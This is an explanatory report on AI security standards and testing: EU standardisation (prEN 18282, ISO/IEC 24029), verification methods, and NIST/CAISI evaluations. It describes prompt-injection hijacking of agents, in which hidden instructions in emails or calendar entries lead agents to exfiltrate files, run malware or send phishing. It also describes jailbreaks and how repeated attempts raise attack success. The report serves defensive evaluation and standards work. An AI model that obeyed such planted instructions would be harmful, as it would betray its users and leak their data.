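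Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act is meant to avoid duplicate work. A high-risk AI system that meets that act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirement of the AI Act, but only if the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. A company can encrypt its data and repair faults quickly but still sell a tool that follows instructions hidden in white text. It would therefore need prEN 18282, or evidence of similar quality, to show that the tool is protected against attacks specific to AI.

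The Cyber Resilience Act covers much of what prEN 18282 leaves out. The first standard under the act, published on 18 November 2026, sets general principles for managing security from design to the end of support. More than 30 standards are in preparation, and Poireault (2026), in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, reported in August that ETSI had begun the approval process for 17 of them. The act as adopted in 2024 applies in full from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's postponed deadline for hiring tools, so a small provider may have to learn two new sets of standards in the same few months.

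### The enquiry and the timetable

The enquiry on prEN 18282 opened on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the planned date. The standards bodies of 34 countries could take part, including seven outside the EU. Danish Standards' *Public Enquiry Seminar*, a free webinar, explained the draft and how to comment on it. The German and Lithuanian standards bodies accepted comments until mid-July.

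CEN and CENELEC do not seem to have published the result. In September, Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, still listed the standard as under development. The latest public forecast, made before the enquiry closed, is for publication on 12 January 2027.

The emergency measures let the two bodies skip the usual formal vote. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* describes a similar but stricter shortcut for ordinary standards, planned for early 2027, which requires the committee to have considered every comment and agreed to no technical changes. The vote takes only four weeks. Preparing a revised text for it would take longer, but the delay would be worthwhile if the enquiry exposed serious gaps, for instance in the clause on generative models.

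### Process requirements or numerical thresholds

The argument for leaving out numerical thresholds is that attacks change faster than committees can revise a standard. If JTC 21 had set a threshold in 2021, it would probably have chosen one for altered images, and a company could have met it with a hiring tool that obeyed any instruction hidden in text. A duty to identify current threats covers attacks that were unknown when the committee wrote the standard. It also lets a company with a low-risk product do less than one whose system helps diagnose cancer.

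The opposing argument is that two companies can both comply and offer very different protection. One hiring company might try 20 crude instructions in English, find that two work, and record that a 10 per cent success rate is acceptable because a recruiter makes the final decision. Its competitor might pay specialists to write 2,000 instructions in six languages and delay release until fewer than ten succeed. Both have identified the threat, chosen measures, run tests and documented their reasons. Unless the hidden text of clause 11 is stricter than its titles suggest, both could claim the presumption of conformity.

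A standard can set a numerical limit on how often deliberate attacks succeed. Google's rules for Android phones allow the strongest class of fingerprint or face unlocking only if fakes, such as a mask or a moulded finger, fool the sensor no more than 7 per cent of the time. This limit works because a laboratory can make a representative set of fakes. Resistance to hidden instructions is harder to measure, because an attacker can phrase the same request in countless ways, and a company that knows the test set can train its model to refuse exactly those phrases. ISO/IEC 24029 has mathematical measures of how well neural networks resist small changes to their input, but these are of little use for testing resistance to a paragraph of persuasive text.

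The objection to pure process is the stronger one here. A voluntary guide can reasonably leave the limit to each company, but a harmonised standard obliges authorities to presume that the company's choice was good enough. Providers of hiring tools also assess themselves, so no outside assessor will challenge a weak justification before the product goes on sale.

The committee could fix this without choosing a universal pass mark. The standard could set a minimum test for each type of system, including the families of attack, the number of attempts and what the attacker knows, and require providers to report the results in a common format. A separate list of attacks, updated every few months, would keep the test current. The first company would then have to tell employers that one in ten hidden instructions gets through, and many would buy from its competitor.

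## ISO/IEC 24029: proving that a neural network resists small changes to its input

A company can test its hiring tool against many hidden instructions, but it learns only whether those particular instructions work. For one narrow class of evasion attack, a developer can prove that no attack up to a stated size will work. The proof applies to classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories such as "stop sign" and "speed limit sign". For a photograph, it covers every pattern of changes within the stated size, even if the attacker slightly alters every pixel.

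### The series and its status

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is the main international work on measuring how well neural networks resist small changes to their input. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is a technical report that surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Statistical methods measure how far performance drops on disturbed data, formal methods provide mathematical proofs, and empirical methods include field trials and benchmarks. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) is the European edition of the same text.

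ISO/IEC (2023) published part 2, on formal methods, as a full international standard in August 2023. Part 3, on statistical methods, is a complete draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for comment in December 2025. Voting had closed by 28 April 2026, but ISO/IEC still lists part 3 as under development. None of the three parts is a harmonised standard.

### What there is to prove

A classifier f is robust at an image x, for a given radius r, if f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ within distance r of x.

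Researchers mostly use two kinds of distance. Under the maximum distance, x′ is within r if no colour value has changed by more than r. The straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each value, so an attacker can make a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to all of them.

Part 2 calls this property stability. ISO/IEC requires anyone who states a stability criterion to define the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property they expect. The criterion must hold across the whole input range, so a set of passing examples is not enough. The clause sets no minimum size of change that a network must resist and no share of images that must pass. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) accordingly classes part 2 as an assessment procedure, a layer below the standards that state requirements.

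A proof of this kind is local, meaning that it covers only one input and its near copies, such as a photograph of a stop sign and slightly altered versions of it. Developers therefore attempt the proof on thousands of test images and report the certified accuracy, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

A global property covers every possible input. ISO/IEC gives the example of systems that keep aircraft from colliding. Their inputs are meaningful quantities, such as distance or speed, so engineers can say which values are possible, but nobody can write down similar limits for every picture of a stop sign.

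### How a verifier works

A verifier is a program that searches for the proof. It calculates how far each neuron's output can move when the input moves within the radius, using the limits from each layer to calculate those for the next until it reaches the network's final output.

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, 0.5 and 0.4, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. Neuron A subtracts the second input from the first and outputs zero if the result is negative. Neuron B adds the inputs and subtracts 0.5. The network classifies the inputs as a stop sign if B's output is larger than A's.

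The simplest verifier bounds each neuron's output separately. A's output lies between 0 and 0.3, and B's between 0.2 and 0.6. In the worst case, B minus A is −0.1, so the verifier cannot rule out a successful attack. But that worst case is impossible, because the first input would have to be 0.6 for A to reach 0.3 and, at the same time, 0.4 for B to fall to 0.2.

A better verifier tracks how both neurons depend on the inputs and checks two cases. If A's subtraction gives a positive result, B minus A equals twice the second input minus 0.5, which is at least 0.1. If the result is zero or less, A outputs zero and B is still at least 0.2. B is larger in both cases, which completes the proof.

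Undecided neurons make verification slow. If 30 neurons could each be active or inactive, there are over a billion combinations to consider. Good verifiers rule out most of them in large groups, but larger networks and larger radii produce more undecided neurons, and the computed limits on neuron values become less precise with each layer. The verifier may find a proof or a counterexample, or it may run out of time without an answer.

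### What verifiers can prove in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual contest. The main track had 24 benchmarks, compared with the 16 listed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

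Verifiers do best on small networks with few inputs. One benchmark has 186 questions about networks that compute which way an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. On some questions, the original runs took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per question. An aviation regulator could reasonably demand a proof for a system like that.

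Resistance to small changes is much harder to prove for image classifiers. For a new benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with methods designed to make proofs easier, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains larger ones, of 64 by 64 pixels, in 200 classes. The radius is the largest change allowed to any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

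| Images and radius | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Correct, with proof | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
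| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Training networks to resist small changes makes them much less accurate. Ordinary classifiers get well over 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images right, while the networks trained to resist changes of 8/255, about 3 per cent of the brightness range, get fewer than 58 per cent right even when nobody attacks them. Few buyers would accept such a loss of accuracy for protection against changes they can barely see.

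The first two rows also show how the computing time needed for proofs limits what they can establish. Because some images remain undecided, the true figure lies between 66 and 73 per cent for the standard network and between 60 and 75 per cent for the wide one, so we can't tell which is more robust. Across all six networks, work on the undecided images alone took about 35 days of computing time.

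A certifier would also have to trust the verifier. The contest recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. In the long term, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that another program can check, and a certifier should ask for such proofs. Even a correct proof can fail to hold for the product, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic and chips round their results.

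The need for expertise is also a barrier, but it is shrinking. Kaulen also entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, partly to see what non-experts could achieve. It found 544 proofs, about a quarter of the winner's total. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came a close second overall and had no recorded errors.

### Randomised smoothing

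A different method avoids the growing number of cases by never looking inside the network. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out its exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It works in four steps:

1. The developer trains a classifier on images with random noise added. The noise in each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
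2. To classify a new image, the system makes many noisy copies, runs the classifier on each and returns the most common answer.
3. To certify that answer, the system runs a fresh batch of perhaps 100,000 noisy copies and counts how often the answer comes up. From the count it calculates a cautious estimate p, chosen so that the true probability is at least p with, say, 99.9 per cent confidence.
4. If p is above one half, the majority answer is the same for every image within a straight-line distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

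Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above the mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. About 90 per cent lies below z = 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

The guarantee holds because altering the image shifts its whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. After a shift of distance d, the winning answer still has a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), regardless of the network's internal structure. No other answer can take the majority until d reaches σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where that minimum falls to one half.

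With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. An attacker who spreads a change of this size evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image can move each value by 0.64 divided by the square root of 150,528, or about 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than half of one brightness step on a screen, which usually divides the scale into 255 steps.

A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each colour value by 0.5 moves the image by a distance of about 17, some 27 times the certified radius. The guarantee would therefore not have covered the stickers that made a classifier misread a stop sign.

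More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise, which lowers both p and the accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5.

Smoothing works on much larger networks than verifiers can usually handle because it only has to run them, but it has to run them many times. A car that used 100,000 copies to certify each frame from a camera taking 30 frames a second would need three million runs a second. The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote, so it doesn't cover the product if a company certifies the smoothed system and then sells the plain network to save computing time.

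The method combines a mathematical theorem with an estimate from random samples, so it falls between parts 2 and 3 of ISO/IEC 24029. The bibliography of the part 3 draft does not list the 2019 paper.

### Why the guarantee does not extend to language models

Size is one obstacle. The contest included two vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on the same design as language models. They had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. A language model with 76 billion parameters is a million times larger. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal, ZonoGPT, for verifying large GPT models, so size may become less of an obstacle.

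The harder problem is deciding what a verifier should prove, and faster verifiers would not solve it. A tiny change to a photograph of a stop sign leaves the right answer the same, but a tiny change to a text can reverse its meaning. "Do not send the file" and "do now send the file" differ by one letter and call for opposite actions. Texts that call for the same response can also look very different. A request for a weapon recipe and the same request rewritten as a scene in a novel may share almost no words, yet a model should refuse both. Any radius around the first request wide enough to include the second would also include many harmless texts that the model should answer.

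Chatbot outputs are also harder to compare than a classifier's. A classifier's label either changes or stays the same, but a chatbot can word a refusal in many ways, so somebody must decide which replies count as the same.

Researchers have obtained guarantees for parts of the problem. The contest's safeNLP benchmark concerns two small classifiers, one that recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot and one that recognises medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers generated variants of a sentence with typos, changed words and new phrasing, and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof covers every generated variant, but a user may use a phrasing that falls outside the box. It also covers only the small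 classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), by Aounon Kumar and colleagues, describes another method, erase-and-check, which protects against jailbreaks that add gibberish to a harmful request. A filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last word, without its last two words, and so on, and blocks the prompt if any version looks harmful. If the attacker has added no more words than the system erases, one version will be exactly the original request, so the filter is certain to block the prompt if it recognises that request as harmful.

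This is a real guarantee, but an attacker can avoid it by rewording the request. The number of checks also rises steeply if the attacker can put the extra words anywhere. For a prompt of 100 words with up to three insertions, the filter would have to check about 167,000 versions, and each check is another chance to block a harmless prompt by mistake.

### Who should choose the change, the measure and the threshold?

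Even for images, a proof needs a radius, and the AI Act doesn't specify one. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that the Act leaves open which disturbances a system must withstand, which measure of its performance must stay stable and how far it may drop. They think the answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model, so no single test can suit every system.

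Two studies tested neural networks that look for disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a network that detected kidney cancer in tissue slides against six adversarial attacks, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a network to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital, then tested it on American X-rays because they were concerned about a change of population. A certified radius would be useful evidence about the first network, but would provide almost none about how well the second works on new patients.

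Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping general standards for shared terms and principles, and adding field-specific standards that list likely disturbances and guide the choice of tests. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of methods and benchmarks, and providers could propose additions to it between revisions of the standards.

They doubted that part 3 of the ISO/IEC series would be specific enough, and the draft confirms their doubt. ISO/IEC requires users of its main tests to set a threshold before the assessment, based on the task and context, but gives no numbers. Users who have not set one at the outset may do so during development, after measuring the system's baseline performance, which makes it easier to choose a threshold the system will pass. The two-sentence clause on measuring adversarial robustness suggests measuring the error rate under a fixed maximum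 change, and its examples include two attack methods from the 2010s. It includes no instruction to adapt attacks to the system's defences, although adaptive attackers have broken many defences that passed such tests.

Tamponi and colleagues report that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wants general standards, with a small number of requirements that apply across sectors and additions for particular sectors only where strictly necessary. The Centre also expects the general requirements to be clear enough to guide the choice of tests. Tamponi and colleagues consider it hardly feasible for requirements to be both that general and that clear, though they accept that general standards are more efficient to write and maintain.

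The efficiency argument is stronger than they acknowledge. JTC 21 took more than three years to finish its first general standard for the Act, and a dozen standards for separate fields would have to be written by the same limited group of experts. A company that sells one image classifier to hospitals, farms and airports would also have to follow several standards.

The repository is the most promising part of their proposal because standards bodies could update it without a new round of votes. They could start with attacks that engineers can describe precisely, such as stickers on traffic signs. The testing clause of prEN 18282 could refer providers to the repository's current tests where they exist. Where there are no such tests, a general standard could at least require providers to state the size and type of change their system withstands. A hospital could then tell whether a "certified"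 scanner withstands changes that might occur in its wards or only changes of half a brightness step.

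## NIST's security guidance and its tests of AI agents

Nobody can prove that an email assistant will ignore every malicious message, so buyers have to rely on tests and precautions that limit the damage. In the United States, much of the guidance on both comes from NIST, which cannot enforce it. Since 2025, the agency has updated its terminology for attacks, begun to adapt the federal catalogue of security controls to AI, and measured how often attackers can take over an AI agent.

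The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, does most of the agent testing. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed CAISI in 2025, and by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that a September executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" but kept the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term still covers simple systems such as spam filters.

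### A vocabulary for attacks

In NIST AI 100-2, the agency attempts to set out a common language for attacks on AI. Without one, two suppliers might mean different things by "poisoning", and a bank couldn't compare their security tests. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), first separates predictive AI, such as a spam filter, from generative AI, such as a chatbot. It then sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's aim, what the attacker controls and how much they know.

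Three of the attacker's aims come from ordinary computer security: making a system unavailable, making it give wrong results, and extracting private information. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, the usual aim of a jailbreak. Four familiar attacks fit the scheme as follows.

| Attack | Stage | Aim | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers make a stop sign look like a speed limit sign | In use | Wrong result | The input |
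| A spammer gets junk mail labelled harmless before a filter learns from it | Training | Wrong result | Some training data and its labels |
| White text in an email tells an assistant to forward the inbox | In use | Private information | A document the model reads |
| A user requests a weapon recipe as a scene in a novel | In use | Misuse | The user's own prompts |

NIST gives each type of attack a number. The numbers are useful because NIST, unlike many security engineers, also uses "prompt injection" for hostile instructions that users type in themselves. A supplier that says it has tested for prompt injection may therefore have tried only jailbreaks. If the supplier cites NISTAML.015, the customer knows the supplier means instructions hidden in other material.

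The attacker's knowledge matters most in designing a test. Vassilev and colleagues assume that a white-box attacker knows both the model and the system's defences. Few real attackers know that much, but testing against such an attacker shows how the system performs in the worst case.

Vassilev and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much risk an organisation should accept. Their document also carries a notice that it "does not establish any legal standard" or legal defence. Texas, however, has based a legal defence on other NIST guidance.

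### The limits of known defences

Cryptographers can often prove that a cipher is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning methods in wide use, so developers adopt defences because they seem to work, and many then fail. Testing a defence properly means trying hard to break it, which takes time, and the researchers who propose a defence often test it too little.

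Some of the limits are mathematical. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that if a model has any chance of behaving in a certain way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Training that makes a harmful answer rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves some prompt that will still produce it. Another result is that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, so adding a detector doesn't avoid the original problem.

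These results do not mean that anyone could find such a prompt in a reasonable time. Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing before release, because it can close off many routes of attack and make the effort too great for most attackers. They doubt that testing is enough on its own when a model has dangerous abilities or people trust it with important decisions.

NIST advises that designers may have to assume some prompt injection attacks will get through. A company could split its email assistant into two models. One would read incoming messages but could take no action, and the other could send mail but would never see a stranger's text. The first would pass on only fixed items, such as a date and a sender's address. An attacker who took over the first model could falsify a date but could not empty the inbox. The assistant would be less useful, since it could no longer carry out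 an unusual request that a colleague had explained in a paragraph.

### From vocabulary to controls

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls. Federal agencies must protect their information systems with controls from it, and many of their suppliers must do the same under contract. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one type of system by selecting the relevant controls and explaining how to apply them.

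Some controls are easy to adapt, such as AC-6 (least privilege), which requires that people and programs get only the access they need. For an agent that books business trips, an overlay could let it read calendars but not payroll files, and require a person to approve any purchase above a set amount. Control SI-10, on checking inputs, is harder to adapt because no software can check a paragraph of English for malicious requests as reliably as it can check that a date field contains a date.

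NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, proposes overlays for five situations: using a generative model such as a chatbot, using or fine-tuning predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. NIST released a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026. It last updated the page on 20 October 2026, when it noted the project's new name and listed no later drafts.

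It was reasonable to start with predictive AI, because engineers understand it best. But fourteen months after the concept paper, the project page still had no draft for agents, which can do more damage than a predictive model if an attacker takes control of them.

The companion Cyber AI Profile is broader. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI and covers protecting AI systems, using AI to defend networks and resisting attackers who use AI. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes the overlays as complementing the profile with guidance on implementation, so an organisation would use the profile to set priorities and an overlay to decide which settings to change. NIST published a preliminary draft of the profile in December 2025 and held a workshop on it the next month, but does not seem to have published a final version.

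The overlays could have more force than most NIST guidance, because agencies already have to work from SP 800-53 and could write a finished overlay into their contracts with AI suppliers. But an overlay would not measure how often attacks on an agent succeed.

### An agent under attack

CAISI's best-known attempt to measure this dates from January 2025, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes experiments with AgentDojo, a free test framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each test, the agent is working on a legitimate task for its user when it comes across data containing an attacker's instructions. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the week's appointments, and one calendar entry might contain an instruction to email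 a security code to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

The agent ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which was among the best models at resisting such attacks. CAISI's staff fixed errors in the framework and added more serious attacks. These often got the agent to download and run an untrusted program, send all the user's cloud files to a stranger, or send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet.

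CAISI then worked with testers from Britain's AI Security Institute to devise attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and Slack settings, which they had not been designed for.

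The agent was the same in both measurements, but a buyer with a limit of 15 per cent would have accepted it on the first result and rejected it on the second. An attack success rate therefore depends on the attackers as well as the agent, and a low rate may only mean that the testers used old attacks. A better team might also have exceeded 81 per cent.

### Why 25 attempts gave 80 per cent

Because a language model's answers vary, an attack that fails once may work the next time. CAISI tested this with five tasks an attacker might give an agent, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 per cent on a single attempt. It rose to 80 per cent when CAISI tried each attack 25 times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked.

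That is a large increase, but much smaller than it would be if every attempt succeeded independently with the same probability p. The chance of at least one success in k attempts would then be 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.57 and k = 25, the chance that every attempt fails would be 0.43^25, which is less than one in a billion, so the attacker would almost always succeed.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 25 attempts | At least one success in 250 attempts |
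|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 22% | 92% |
| 5% | 72% | Over 99.9% |
| 57% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The calculation goes wrong because p differs from case to case. If the attack never worked in one fifth of the cases and worked 71 per cent of the time in the others, the average success rate on the first attempt would be 0.8 × 0.71, or 57 per cent. After 25 attempts, the attacker would have succeeded in practically all of the cases where the attack could work, which is 80 per cent of the total. The real rates surely varied more than this. But as the table shows, even a 5 per cent chance per attempt grows to 72 per cent over 25 attempts, so the agent must have resisted almost every attempt in a good number of cases.

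This is mildly good news for defenders, because if engineers can find out why the agent resisted the attacks in those cases, they may be able to extend the protection to others. However, CAISI repeated the same attacks, while a real attacker would rewrite a message that had failed 25 times.

The 57 and 80 per cent figures are of little use to a buyer on their own. The average covers both the harmless email and the ransom demand. CAISI found that the agent often ran a malicious program but was much less likely to steal the files, though a company might reasonably worry more about the theft. A useful test report would give a separate rate for each type of harm, along with the number of attempts and how long the testers had to develop their attacks. The right number of attempts depends on the product. An attacker can email an assistant 25 times for almost nothing, but a job applicant usually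 gets one chance to fool a hiring tool.

The model in these tests is two years old, and the percentages do not describe any current product. The lesson about method is less dated, and CAISI's later work supports it.

### DeepSeek and the 2026 competition

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

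Those results came from attacks that CAISI had chosen. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from early 2026, reports on a contest in which members of the public devised their own attacks. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest, and CAISI helped to analyse the data. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every model.

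On average, that is about 19,000 attempts per model, so one success against each shows only that none was completely secure. Buyers can learn more from the differences between models. Attacks succeeded far more often against some than others, and the more capable models were not consistently safer, so a company can't assume that paying for a more powerful model will improve its security.

In the contest, attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but attacks that worked on weak models seldom worked on strong ones. A laboratory that builds its test set by attacking a weak model will therefore probably overrate the security of every good product it tests. It would do better to start with attacks that have beaten the strongest models, then add some designed for the product being tested.

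### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI launched a programme for agents in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes its three "pillars". The first is to help industry develop standards for agents and keep the United States influential in international standards bodies. The second is to support open protocols, the shared rules that agents from different companies use to exchange information with each other and with other software. The third is research on security and identity. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), that research includes security tests that would help people compare products.

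The programme began with a request for information on how to secure agents, which CAISI had issued a month earlier. ANSI, which coordinates American standards, reports in *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) that CAISI wanted concrete examples and case studies and would use the answers to develop voluntary guidelines. The law firm Pillsbury lists the request's topics, which include weaknesses specific to agents, human supervision, testing, and keeping records of what an agent has done.

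NIST also published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation. When an agent logs in with an employee's password, the company's other systems can't distinguish between them, and the agent can do whatever the employee can. If the agent has its own identity, the company can give it narrower permissions, see in the logs what it did, and revoke its access without locking the employee out. These measures limit what a hijacker gains, but they don't prevent hijacking. NIST may follow the paper with a demonstration of how existing identity standards can work for agents.

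The part most relevant to principle 1(b) of the 2019 order was a series of sessions, planned for April 2026, in which CAISI would hear from banks, health care and education about what kept them from adopting AI. Security is one of the obstacles. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, quotes CAISI as saying that worries about agent security in government agencies "hinder adoption today". For agents, then, the order's two aims partly support each other, since a hospital that trusted the security tests would have one less reason to avoid using agents.

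The second and third pillars can still conflict. An agent that connects easily to thousands of outside services is more useful, but it also reads more text that an attacker could have written. A protocol that makes connections easy without separating trusted instructions from untrusted data would therefore advance the second pillar while weakening the third.

NIST promised research, guidelines and other results "in the months ahead". By early December 2026, there was no sign of a finished guideline or standard from the Initiative. Ten months is short for standards work, but companies have been selling agents during that time.

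### Benchmarks and unseen test data

NIST has meanwhile been drafting advice for people who run their own tests. NIST AI 800-2, a CAISI draft from January 2026, covers how to choose and run automated benchmarks for language models and how to report the results. In August NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft's four-stage method, which an organisation can use to design an assessment around its own aims so that it need not rely on a general-purpose test. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

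Tailored tests suit the buyer but make it harder to compare products. Public benchmarks allow comparison but can be contaminated, because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. A model that can solve 60 of 100 problems and has memorised the answers to 30 of the others will score 90, and nobody can tell from the score which answers it worked out. Security tests have the same problem when developers train their models on published attacks.

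NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation on 27 July 2026 and keeps its test data secret. An organisation can submit suitable unpublished data with a task and learn how well leading models perform on it. A developer can submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. NIST (2026) plans to publish a ranking of named models, with the uncertainty in each score.

The programme is still very small. It started with three tests and results from one model. The tests, on image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, measure how well models do a job, not how well they resist attack. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that results on these tasks may not carry over to other tasks or data. It intends to expand to hundreds of tests, but its road map sets no dates and ties the pace to capacity and the number of organisations taking part.

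A hijacking test would fit this design well. NIST could keep a private collection of attacks, add to it regularly and test every submitted agent against it. Developers could not train their agents on the attacks, and buyers could compare agents' results.

When a test is secret, outsiders can't check its questions. CAISI's staff were able to find errors in AgentDojo's hijacking scenarios because ETH Zurich had published the scenarios. Similar errors in a secret test could go unnoticed for years. NIST could reduce that risk by letting a few outside experts inspect the data under a confidentiality agreement, and by releasing old questions once it has replaced them.

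CAISSI has also begun to use a private company's test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses. Scale AI developed it under a research agreement with the centre and tested about 30 models. On average, the models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. The models usually answered even when they identified that a question might be dangerous. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the data had to be new to the models because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

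### Independence, staff and access

The arrangement with Scale gives the government expertise that it would struggle to hire, but it also makes the government depend on a company with its own interests. Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025. Fenkell said that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. That is the right division of labour, but officials can only do this if they have enough specialists to find faults in the test.

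That is uncertain, because NIST lost hundreds of employees in 2025 and it is no longer clear that the centre controls its own leadership. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier.

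One sensible reason for closer coordination is that someone has to settle disagreements between agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that several agencies share responsibility for the voluntary disclosure of new models under the June 2026 executive order. But a measurement agency is useful because people believe its figures even when they are inconvenient for the government. Those figures are harder to believe when the officials who run the tests answer to people who promote the American AI industry.

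Lutnick presented the DeepSeek evaluation as evidence that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The measurements may well be right, and the competition independently supports the claim that models differ greatly. But NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), another prominent evaluation of a named developer, also concerns a Chinese model. If the centre publishes detailed criticism mainly of foreign products, customers will know less about the weaknesses of the American products that most of them use.

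Unequal access adds to this imbalance. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI could test them without asking. CAISI can attack an American company's product through the public service, as it did with Claude, but it needs the company's cooperation to examine an unreleased model or one without its safeguards. A company that dislikes the results can decline to cooperate next time.

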